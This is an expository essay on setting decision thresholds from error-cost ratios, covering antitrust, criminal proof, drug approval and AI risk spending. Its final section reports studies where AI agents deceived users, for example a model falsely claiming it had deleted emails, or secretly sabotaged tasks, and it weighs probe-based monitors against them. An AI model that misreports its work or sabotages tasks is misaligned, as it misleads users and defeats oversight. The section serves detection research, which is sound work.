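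McChesney (2010), in *Easterbrook on Errors*, restates the argument sympathetically and applies it to cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Each member can gain by cheating the others, so cartels should fall apart by themselves. According to Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, the Supreme Court has deeply embedded in antitrust law the claim that false alarms do more harm than missed violations.

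Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, accepted the use of decision theory, which is itself neutral, but thought that conservatives had biased it against enforcement through a series of mistaken assumptions about markets and courts. Baker conceded that the stricter rules of the 1970s had probably discouraged some useful practices.

Easterbrook's most important assumption is that competitors bring prices down often and quickly enough to keep the harm from missed violations small. They do bring prices down where they can enter a market easily, but General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox lost their dominance only after decades. Powerful companies also block competitors, as Microsoft did with rival web browsers. A study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990 found that they lasted more than eight years on average. Antitrust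 enforcement had ended 80 percent of them, so many would probably have lasted longer without it.

Bad precedents are less permanent than Easterbrook supposed. The Supreme Court took seven years to abandon one widely criticised antitrust ruling and ten to overrule another. Before the Court reverses a ruling, lower courts may read it narrowly, Congress may override it, and companies may find another way to get most of the same benefit. Rulings that mistakenly allow harmful conduct can also become precedents. For about a decade, lower courts let drug companies pay the makers of cheap generic copies to stay off the market, until the Supreme Court intervened in 2013.

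If both errors do the same harm each year, the cost ratio is the ratio of how long they last. Suppose a harmful practice that a court wrongly allows lasts 5 years, and a useful practice that a court wrongly bans stays banned for 50. The cost ratio is then 0.1, and a court should ban a practice only if it is at least 91 percent sure of harm. If the errors instead last 8 and 10 years, which is closer to Baker's figures, the ratio is 0.8 and the threshold is 56 percent.

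Baker also disputed the idea that monopolies do little harm while they last. Some defenders argue that monopolies innovate because they can keep the profits, but Baker cites evidence that escaping competition or keeping up with rivals is commonly the stronger incentive. Restrictive contracts with suppliers or shops can also do further harm, because a monopolist can gain by using them to shut out alternatives. Other defenders argue that such contracts can't make things worse because a monopolist already takes all the profit there is, but that is true only if it has no actual or potential rivals and its customers have nothing else to buy.

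Baker also objects to how conservatives used evidence, and this objection applies well beyond antitrust. They pointed out that competitive companies often use the practices in question and that studies find little harm from them. These findings give only a base rate, and the cases that reach court are not a random sample, because something about them usually looked suspicious. Researchers also often collected their data where the law already restrained the practice, so the harm may have been rare because the law deterred it.

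Comparing places with and without the restraint is a better test. Baker describes an unpublished study by MacKay and Smith of resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer sets minimum prices for shops. In 2007 the Supreme Court dropped its automatic ban on the practice, but some states kept theirs. The study covered more than 1,000 categories of consumer goods. When prices changed, they were usually higher and sales usually lower in the 15 most permissive states than in the 9 strictest, which suggests the ban had been preventing some harm. Similarly, a heavily guarded chatbot may have a low rate of misuse because of its guards, so the low rate is weak evidence that they are unnecessary.

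Baker's remaining objections are about the courts. Easterbrook had warned that companies sue their rivals to suppress competition. Baker saw no reason to think that unsuccessful companies sway judges and officials more than large defendants do. Some conservatives also doubted that judges could tell useful practices from harmful ones. Baker replied that judges should then find price-fixing just as hard to assess, yet the same people want courts to punish it. A wish for clear rules does not favour permission either, since a complete ban is as clear as a complete exemption. Finally, Baker objected that the Supreme Court had restricted private lawsuits because of their expense without weighing the harm they deter.

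Baker's evidence about how long errors last has gaps too. The cartel study covers only cartels that the authorities caught, and two abandoned rulings are a small sample. The original ban on resale price maintenance lasted 96 years, but the Court began to narrow it within a decade, and people still disagree about whether it was a mistake. Still, Easterbrook's argument depends on misses being clearly shorter-lived than false alarms, and Baker's examples are enough to cast doubt on that. Anyone who claims that one type of error corrects itself should be able to say what will correct it and how long that will take.

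### When one error wrongs someone

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the cost ratio is 0.1, and a court should convict only if it is at least 91 percent sure of guilt. The first antitrust calculation gave the same threshold, but for a different reason.

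This ratio is hard to justify by adding up harm, because ten freed criminals may well hurt more people than one wrongful conviction does. The usual defence is that the errors differ in kind. The state itself inflicts harm when a court convicts an innocent person, who has a right not to be punished, whereas acquitting a guilty person is a failure to prevent harm that somebody else may do. People who think that only total harm matters will reject this distinction. Even those who accept it may believe that the state also owes protection to future victims, in which case the two errors differ less.

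The ratio makes more sense as a judgement about how bad each error is, and therefore about how sure a court should be in each case, than as a target for the total number of errors, though it is easy to misread that way. A court that has convicted one innocent person and acquitted five guilty ones could reach ten to one by acquitting five more guilty defendants, which would help nobody innocent.

The moral argument weakens when a false alarm takes away little that anyone had a right to, or when a miss also wrongs someone. A chatbot company that refuses a harmless question may be treating an innocent person as a suspect, but that person loses only an answer, not their freedom. A company that releases a dangerous product creates a risk and imposes it on people who never agreed to it, so the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it counts against release.

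### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a general rule in environmental policy for acting before the evidence is complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction but leaves open how much a precaution may cost. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists produced the Wingspread statement, which calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment. It also changes the default by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

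Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because, taken seriously, it "leads in no direction at all". There are risks on every side, so a rule against taking risks forbids acting, not acting and everything in between. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he grants that the principle can work as a kind of regulatory insurance and draw attention to neglected problems, but he doesn't think this is enough to defend it as a general rule.

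The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates the difficulty with an example that the encyclopedia retells. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. Scientists disagree about which of three situations they are in.

| | Only iron will save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
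|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Hansson favours a rule called maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case. Here that means doing nothing. Other philosophers prefer minimax regret, which minimises how far the choice could fall short of the best option in hindsight. That means adding iron, which could fall short by 5, while doing nothing could fall short by 7. Each rule has defenders who consider it precautionary. If anyone could estimate the probabilities, comparing average losses would settle the choice. Adding iron would be better whenever the chance that only iron will save the lake exceeds 5/12, or about 42 percent.

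Maximin ignores probabilities, which makes it a poor general rule. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first even if the second is 99 percent likely to pay 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 for using maximin only under four conditions, which draw on the work of John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
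- The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's version avoids Sunstein's objection by covering fewer cases. If both acting and not acting could end in an unacceptable outcome, no option guarantees an acceptable minimum, and the principle doesn't apply. The conditions also help locate disagreements. Gardiner thinks the controversy over precautions against climate change is really about whether the conditions hold, such as which outcomes are unacceptable. With AI, the second condition would be contentious, because people who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about the gains.

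Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, but it fits the first condition less well than it seems to, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. People insure their houses mainly to avoid the worst case, even when they know how unlikely it is. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) similarly argues that avoiding risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than disliking unknown probabilities. On this view, people can give extra weight to the worst case without ignoring everything else. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticizes Gardiner's principle more fundamentally, arguing that it doesn't match our intuitions about when to be careful and suggesting that a few different practices from navigation match them better.

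### Tiny chances of vast harm

Gardiner's demand for realistic threats also addresses a problem with the argument from greater harm. As the harm of a miss grows, the probability needed to justify acting falls towards zero, so a large enough harm seems to justify any precaution. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *Pascal's Mugging* with a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless a passer-by hands over five dollars. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but if it has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being true and 10³⁰ lives are at stake, the expected loss from refusing is ten billion lives.

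Being more sceptical doesn't help much, because the mugger can name a larger number. A few extra symbols can make a number unimaginably larger while hardly making the claim more complicated. If simpler claims get higher probabilities, as in some formal versions of Occam's razor, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. In the dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the mugger offers a vast reward instead of making a threat, and the philosopher Blaise Pascal hands over his wallet. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations of expected value.

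A simple solution would be to limit how much an unlikely outcome can count by capping its probability multiplied by its value, as *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes. But Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that both "reckless" and "timid" theories are hard to accept. Reckless theories recommend giving up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous, and they conflict with very plausible principles for comparing gambles. Timid theories avoid this but permit people to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.

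There is also a reply that doesn't depend on choosing between these theories. Even if the threat might be real, the passer-by should pay only if paying makes the deaths less likely. Perhaps the stranger is an evil tempter who will kill the people if the passer-by *does* pay. That is absurd, but so is the original threat, and *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that the mugger's words don't favour one story enough over the other. The expected benefit of paying is

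(chance of disaster after refusing − chance of disaster after paying) × harm.

If nobody can tell whether the difference in brackets is positive or negative, making the harm larger doesn't help to decide.

An argument that vast harm justifies a precaution must also show that the precaution reduces the overall chance of such harm. Otherwise, the same argument could justify doing the opposite. For example, banning a risky AI experiment might prevent a disaster, or it might move the work to a less careful laboratory. Supporters of the ban have to explain why the first effect is likely to be larger.

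High stakes alone don't make an argument a case of Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* warns that people sometimes apply the term to any high-stakes case, regardless of the probability. Someone who believes there is a 5 percent chance of disaster, and can explain how a precaution would lower that chance, is reasoning like someone who buys insurance.

### Testing for attachment to the status quo

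People may also defend a default simply because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test*, an article about enhancing human intelligence. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to ask whether it would be good to reduce it. Someone who objects to both changes is implying that the present value is at least as good as the values on either side of it. Few of the possible values can have that property, so it would be surprising if the present one did. The burden of proof therefore shifts to the person defending the present value.

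Suppose a chatbot refuses 2 percent of requests, and a manager objects both to lowering the figure to 1 percent and to raising it to 4 percent. The manager needs a reason for preferring 2 percent. There may be a good one, and Bostrom and Ord accept that there often is. The company may have chosen its threshold by measuring how bad each kind of error is, or users may have adapted to the current rule so thoroughly that any change would disrupt them.

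People who want change can fail a similar test. Baker points out that American antitrust rules are already far more lenient than those of the 1970s, so the arguments for loosening the old rules don't automatically justify loosening today's. Even if a false alarm does ten times as much harm as a miss, courts should stop becoming more lenient at some point, and people who want to go further should say where that point is.

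The reversal test works best for quantities that can go up or down by degrees. It is harder to apply to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release an AI model. But a company can raise or lower the amount of evidence it requires before release, and someone who opposes both changes should be able to explain why the current level is right.

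## How can the two costs be put into numbers?

Justifying a threshold requires an estimate of the cost ratio. There are four common ways to get one: count both harms in the same unit, ask people which trade-offs they would accept, work backwards from a threshold already in use, or calculate how large the ratio would have to be to change the decision. All four are rough, and the errors can be large enough to reverse the decision.

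### Counting both harms in one unit

Nesse's lion example was easy to quantify because both errors could be measured in calories. Medicine has a similar unit, the disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication 0.519.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used these weights to ask how much evidence the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should require before approving a drug. The usual standard accepts a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial, whatever the disease. Here a miss is approving a useless drug that has side effects, and a false alarm is rejecting a useful one. (Statisticians use the opposite labels, because a drug trial tests for benefit rather than danger.)

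In an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measured the severity of each disease as

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease),

where a year lived with a disability counts in proportion to its weight. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment, measured the same way, scored 0.07. The cost ratio is the side-effect score divided by the severity of the disease. So approving a useless drug is about a tenth as bad as rejecting a useful one for pancreatic cancer, and 1.4 times as bad for prostate cancer.

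The researchers also counted harm during the trial. If the drug is useless, the people who take it suffer its side effects. If it works, enlarging the trial delays it for everyone else. For each person added to each group, they set the harm of that delay at 0.004 percent of the harm of rejecting a working drug, so a trial with 1,000 people in each group loses 4 percent of the drug's potential benefit. Assuming an even chance that the drug works, they looked for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

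| Disease | Severity | Cost ratio | People per group | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The best error rate was above 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and below it for the other five. The published version puts the best rate at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

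If a drug is as likely to work as not, the default reverses at a disease severity of 0.07, where the two costs are equal. If a trial provided no evidence either way, the FDA should then approve a drug for a more severe disease and reject one for a milder disease. It should reject a pancreatic cancer drug only if it is at least 91 percent sure that the drug is useless, which is about how sure of guilt Blackstone's ratio requires a court to be. For a prostate cancer drug, it needs to be only 42 percent sure.

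Severity explains only part of the difference in error rates, because larger trials produce fewer errors of both kinds. If the two kinds of error were equally bad, the best error rates for trials of these sizes would be about 8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. So the usual standard is too loose for prostate cancer mainly because a larger trial would be worthwhile.

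A common unit makes the two harms comparable, but someone still has to decide what to count. The severity score counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of a wrongful rejection, as if the drug would have cured everyone, but many useful drugs do much less. If a pancreatic cancer drug removed only a tenth of the burden, the harm of rejecting it would be about 0.07 per patient, the same as the harm from a useless drug's side effects. The case for approving by default would disappear, and the best error rate for a trial of the same size would fall from 28 percent to about 8 percent. The score for side effects is also a national average, although some drugs are far more toxic than others.

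The results also depend on the assumed chance that the drug works. Raising that chance from 50 to 60 percent raises the best error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. Montazerhodjat and Lo argue that the FDA should use its inside knowledge of the industry to estimate this chance. They suggest an advisory board of patient representatives to help estimate the costs, since people dying of cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company's shareholders do about lawsuits.

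### Asking people

Researchers can ask people how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a systematic review of 82 studies, shows how much the answers vary. In an American survey from 2000, 80 percent of respondents would accept 100 false alarms for each life saved, 63 percent would accept 500, and 37 percent would accept 10,000 or more. The median respondent's cost ratio was therefore between 500 and 10,000.

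In a French discrete choice experiment, people chose between imaginary screening programmes, and researchers used their choices to work out how many needless biopsies they would accept to prevent one death. The average was 47.8. A biopsy is worse than most false alarms, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies. But only 48 percent of participants would accept even 30 biopsies, so a minority with a very high tolerance must have raised the average. A policy based on that average would allow more needless biopsies than most participants wanted.

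People may also misunderstand the question. In one survey, only 33 percent of participants could identify the definition of overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Better information can change people's answers. In a small American study, a video about the benefits and harms of screening cut the share of women who intended to be screened in their forties from 85 to 49 percent. On a New Zealand citizens' jury, 10 of 11 women switched from supporting public screening for that age group to opposing it. The reviewers rated most of the evidence on these trade-offs as low-certainty.

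The cost ratio a survey produces also depends on who answers it. A woman deciding about screening would herself be harmed by either error. With a chatbot, over-refusal mostly harms users, while misuse may mostly harm strangers. A survey of users alone would probably put the cost ratio too low.

### Working backwards from a threshold

Another option is to infer the cost ratio from the threshold an institution already uses, as with the factory alarm that flagged 5 percent of good products. This assumes the threshold is the best one for the institution's purposes. Montazerhodjat and Lo applied this method to a conventional drug trial, which approves 2.5 percent of useless drugs and, in one version, 90 percent of useful ones. That trial would be best for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied.

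By their formula, the FDA would be acting as if approving a useless drug were about 3 times as bad as rejecting a useful one. But the same 2.5 percent threshold implies a ratio of 4 if the trial detects 85 percent of useful drugs, and 1.8 if it detects 95 percent. A cost ratio can be inferred from a threshold only if the test's detection rate is also known.

The answer also depends on how the institution is assumed to have reasoned. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) illustrates this with a test that approves a useless treatment 5 percent of the time. Suppose a regulator chooses the test with the smallest worst-case loss, and counts a wrongful rejection as 1 point and a wrongful approval as *K* points. The worst case for approvals is a useless treatment, with an average loss of 0.05 × *K*. The worst case for rejections is a treatment barely better than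 useless, which the test rejects almost 95 percent of the time, for an average loss of about 0.95. The two losses are equal when *K* is 19.

A regulator could instead minimise worst-case regret. Tetenov's *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* defines regret as the expected loss of welfare from choosing the inferior treatment, so large mistakes count for more than small ones. If the regulator minimises worst-case regret, the same 5 percent threshold implies that it gives losses 102 times the weight of gains.

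The threshold may not reflect a judgement about harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the usual error rates to manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less damage than rejecting a good cancer drug. Tetenov suggests that a strict test could also discourage bad applications, in which case the threshold would depend on trial costs and profits rather than on how much harm a useless drug does. A company that knows its drug is useless won't pay for a trial if the chance of passing is lower than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. With a trial costing $119.2 million and a profit of $802 million, any error rate below 14.9 percent would deter the company. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, the rate would have to be below 2.7 percent.

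A threshold's long use doesn't make it better evidence of the two costs. *FDA Guidance on Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2026) still lists a fixed rate of wrongful approvals as the first approach to designing trials that start from a prior probability. The cost ratio that a threshold implies is most useful for challenging the threshold. If an institution learns that its threshold treats one error as 100 times worse than the other, and nobody there can defend that figure, it has a reason to reconsider.

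### Break-even analysis

Sometimes a rough idea of the costs is enough to make a decision. In break-even analysis, an analyst calculates the odds against danger and judges whether the cost ratio is likely to be higher or lower, because the right choice changes where the two are equal.

Suppose delaying a product by a month would cost $50 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an accident. The break-even ratio is 999, so the accident would have to cost about $50 billion to justify the delay. Two engineers who estimate the accident's cost at $1 billion and $10 billion can still agree not to delay.

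But the break-even point depends on the probability of an accident, which may be as uncertain as the costs. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100, the break-even cost falls to about $5 billion and the two engineers disagree again. So it helps to calculate the break-even point for several probabilities and for different estimates of how well the precaution would work.

### How much to spend on preventing extinction

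The economist Charles Jones used both a common unit and a break-even calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) to estimate what Americans should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He had earlier studied how much of that risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth, but this paper took AI's development as given.

Jones measures the costs in money. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, this could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income every year, before allowing for how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its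 GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones admits there is little sense that this was the right amount.

To allow for effectiveness, Jones assumed that spending *x* would leave a risk of

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and leaves people with less to consume. The best amount is where the value of the lives saved by the last dollar equals the value of what people would otherwise have bought with it.

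In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

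| Assumption | Best spending per year (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
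| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |

The best amount to spend falls if spending is less effective than in the baseline, because the money buys less safety. It also falls if spending is much more effective, because a smaller sum buys most of the available safety. Counting one future generation, as large as the present one, raises the best amount to 29.5 percent.

Jones also worked out when the best amount would be zero. As an approximation, it is zero when

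ξ × *T* × willingness to pay < 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the risk could fall to a third of its baseline value before the best level of spending became zero. Solving the full equation puts the break-even risk at about 0.24 percent, far below the median of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, that Jones cites from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. But a higher risk doesn't justify spending if the money does nothing to reduce it.

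Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations. The simulations varied the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, along with effectiveness and timing. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of runs, zero in 33.1 percent, and in between in fewer than 2 percent, so small changes in the assumptions can change the best amount from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars.

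Jones chose these ranges and treated every value within each as equally likely. There is no data on how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and the result depends heavily on that number. The simulations also find the best amount for someone who knows which scenario is real. A government that doesn't know has to choose one amount for all the scenarios, and neither the average nor the share of zeros gives that amount. Still, the case for spending more than we do now doesn't require much precision. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is" but thought it was far above current spending. One percent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

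### When only a range is available

These methods often leave a wide range of possible cost ratios, so the next step is to check whether the decision is the same at both ends. If the ratio is between 20 and 500, the threshold for treating a case as dangerous is between 4.8 and 0.2 percent. A case with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous is above the threshold throughout that range, and a case with a 0.1 percent chance is below it, so neither needs a more precise estimate of the ratio. A case with a 1 percent chance does, because the decision changes at a ratio of 99.

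Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its new AI model is dangerous. Holding back a harmless model would cost $10 million. Releasing a dangerous one would cost either $200 million or $5 billion, and the company's experts disagree about which. If the company can estimate how likely each figure is, it can compare the expected losses. If it can't, it could instead use minimax regret, the rule that favoured adding iron to Hansson's lake. This rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best option.

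| | Average loss if a miss costs $200 million | Average loss if a miss costs $5 billion | Expected loss if the higher figure has a 10% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $2 million | $50 million | $6.8 million | $40.1 million |
| Hold back | $9.9 million | $9.9 million | $9.9 million | $7.9 million |

Releasing has the lower expected loss, but minimax regret favours holding back. The largest regret from releasing is $40.1 million (50 − 9.9), while the largest regret from holding back is $7.9 million (9.9 − 2). The two rules would agree if the higher figure had more than about a 16 percent chance of being right.

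Minimising the worst-case regret can be less cautious than minimising the worst-case loss. Tetenov points out that a regulator who minimised the worst-case loss would never approve a new treatment, since any of them might be harmful. One who minimised the worst-case regret would approve every treatment with an estimated benefit above zero, because regret also includes the benefits patients lose when the regulator rejects a good treatment.

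The rule's main weakness is that it depends only on the ends of the range, however unlikely they are. If the company's highest estimate were $1.5 billion instead of $5 billion, the largest regret from releasing would be only $5.1 million, and minimax regret would favour release. An expert who wanted to stop the release could do so by proposing a high enough estimate. If the company can give even rough probabilities, expected loss is usually the better guide, and a large regret is a reason to check those probabilities.

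The company may also be able to investigate before deciding. If there is a 10 percent chance that the higher figure is right, learning which figure is correct would cut the company's expected loss from $6.8 million to $2.8 million, because it would release the model if the lower figure were right and hold it back otherwise. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to $4 million to the company.

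## How many false alarms are acceptable when checking models for deception?

Suppose a company checks a million conversations with its AI model, and the model deceives the user in 1 in 10,000 of them. The company's detector catches 90 percent of the deceptive conversations and flags 1 percent of the honest ones. Nearly all the flags are wrong because deceptive conversations are so rare.

| | Deceptive | Honest |
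|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 9,999 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 989,901 |

Precision is 0.9 percent, or 111 false alarms for every deceptive conversation caught. Treating every flagged conversation as deceptive is therefore worthwhile only if missing a deceptive conversation is more than about 111 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

Rearranging the earlier rule for likelihood ratios gives the highest false-alarm rate the company should accept:

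highest acceptable rate = detection rate × odds of deception × cost ratio.

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is 9 percent, and at a ratio of 10 it is 0.09 percent. Above that limit, the flags aren't worth acting on. The best threshold is usually stricter, because acting on a flag has to be worthwhile even for the least suspicious conversation flagged, not just on average.

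The company can discuss the cost ratio in a meeting, but it needs experiments to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates. Several teams published such experiments in 2026.

### How a detector reads internal activity

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes several thousand numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is lying. Researchers train the probe, without changing the model, by running labelled lies and honest answers through the model, recording the activations, and adjusting the probe until it separates the two groups as well as it can.

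The simplest probe multiplies each activation *h* by a learned weight *w* and adds a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

A simple probe on one layer of Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, needs only 4,097 learned numbers. More elaborate probes combine several layers and many tokens. Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe costs far less than running a second LLM to read every conversation. It might also catch a lie that looks honest in the model's written output.

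### High scores and low detection rates

In *AgentDecept* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. They added pressures such as an order from a superior or a corrupted file, which produced 477 versions of the tasks. An LLM judge compared what each model told the user with the log of what it had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to delete old email threads. It used up its allowed searches, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted them all. The share of runs that the judge called deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the models were deliberately put under pressure, these rates are weak evidence of the base rate in ordinary use.

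The team also trained probes to spot the misleading reports. It replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the probes read the activity of a model processing a lie it hadn't told. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. But the probe caught 18.9 percent of the deceptive runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, 56.8 percent at 2 percent, and all of them at 5 percent. The 56.8 percent figure is 21 of only 37 deceptive runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 71 percent.

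AUROC can hide this because it averages over every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all honest cases. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on AI agents that had secret instructions to do something harmful alongside the user's task. In one test, an LLM that read the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.976 and a probe had 0.980, but at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the LLM caught 35 percent of the sabotage steps and the probe caught 73 percent. Another LLM, GPT-6.1 Sol, couldn't operate at a 1 percent false-alarm rate because between 4.6 and 11.9 percent of harmless steps got its highest suspicion score or were blocked by its provider, which the researchers counted as the highest score.

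Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. The next table shows how one of their stronger probes did on 14 sabotage scenarios. A step is one round of reasoning and tool use, and every step from the first act of sabotage onwards counts as dangerous.

| Model under watch | Detection at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
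|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 83% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 76% | 89% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 29% | 42% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 14% | 19% | 28% |

Probes generally worked better on larger models, which is encouraging if the most capable models are also the most dangerous. But the same kind of probe caught 73 percent of sabotage steps in one large model and only 29 percent in another, Nemotron-3 Ultra, where a much simpler probe caught 46 percent. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so a company that had to choose its threshold in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

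### A false-alarm rate per what?

Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but set the false-alarm rate per turn, and a run averaged 16 turns. If every honest turn had an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest 16-turn run would have a 28 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Deceptive runs would then be only about twice as likely to be flagged as honest ones.

The turns probably aren't independent, since whatever sets off the probe once in a run may well do so again. The AUROC, which seems to compare whole runs (37 deceptive and 295 others), provides a rough check. If it does compare whole runs, a threshold that catches 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs can flag at most about 5 percent of the others (0.021 / 0.432), because a higher rate would pull the AUROC below 0.979. The false alarms would then have to be concentrated in a few runs.

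The difference matters a great deal when deception is rare. If 1 run in 10,000 is deceptive, the same published detection rate gives these results:

| False-alarm rate per run | False alarms per million runs | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, if a run were a single turn | about 20,000 | 350 |
| 5%, the most that the AUROC seems to allow | about 50,000 | 880 |
| 28%, if turns were independent | about 276,000 | 4,900 |

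Longer runs make the problem worse. In the larger of the two sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2,882 runs of Qwen3.5-397B contained 191,046 steps, or about 66 per run. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step, a harmless run of that length would produce 0.66 false alarms on average, and about half would have at least one if the steps were independent. Keeping false alarms to 1 percent of runs would then require a rate of about 0.015 percent per step. The test had roughly 105,000 harmless steps, so the estimate of that rate would be based on only about 16 false alarms.

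Length also makes detection easier. Sabotage in these runs typically went on for dozens of steps, so a probe that catches most steps will nearly always catch at least one. Its usefulness then depends on how early it does so, which a per-step detection rate doesn't measure. A fair comparison needs the detection and false alarm rates in the same unit, preferably the one that someone will act on. If staff investigate runs, they need to know what share of honest runs they will have to investigate.

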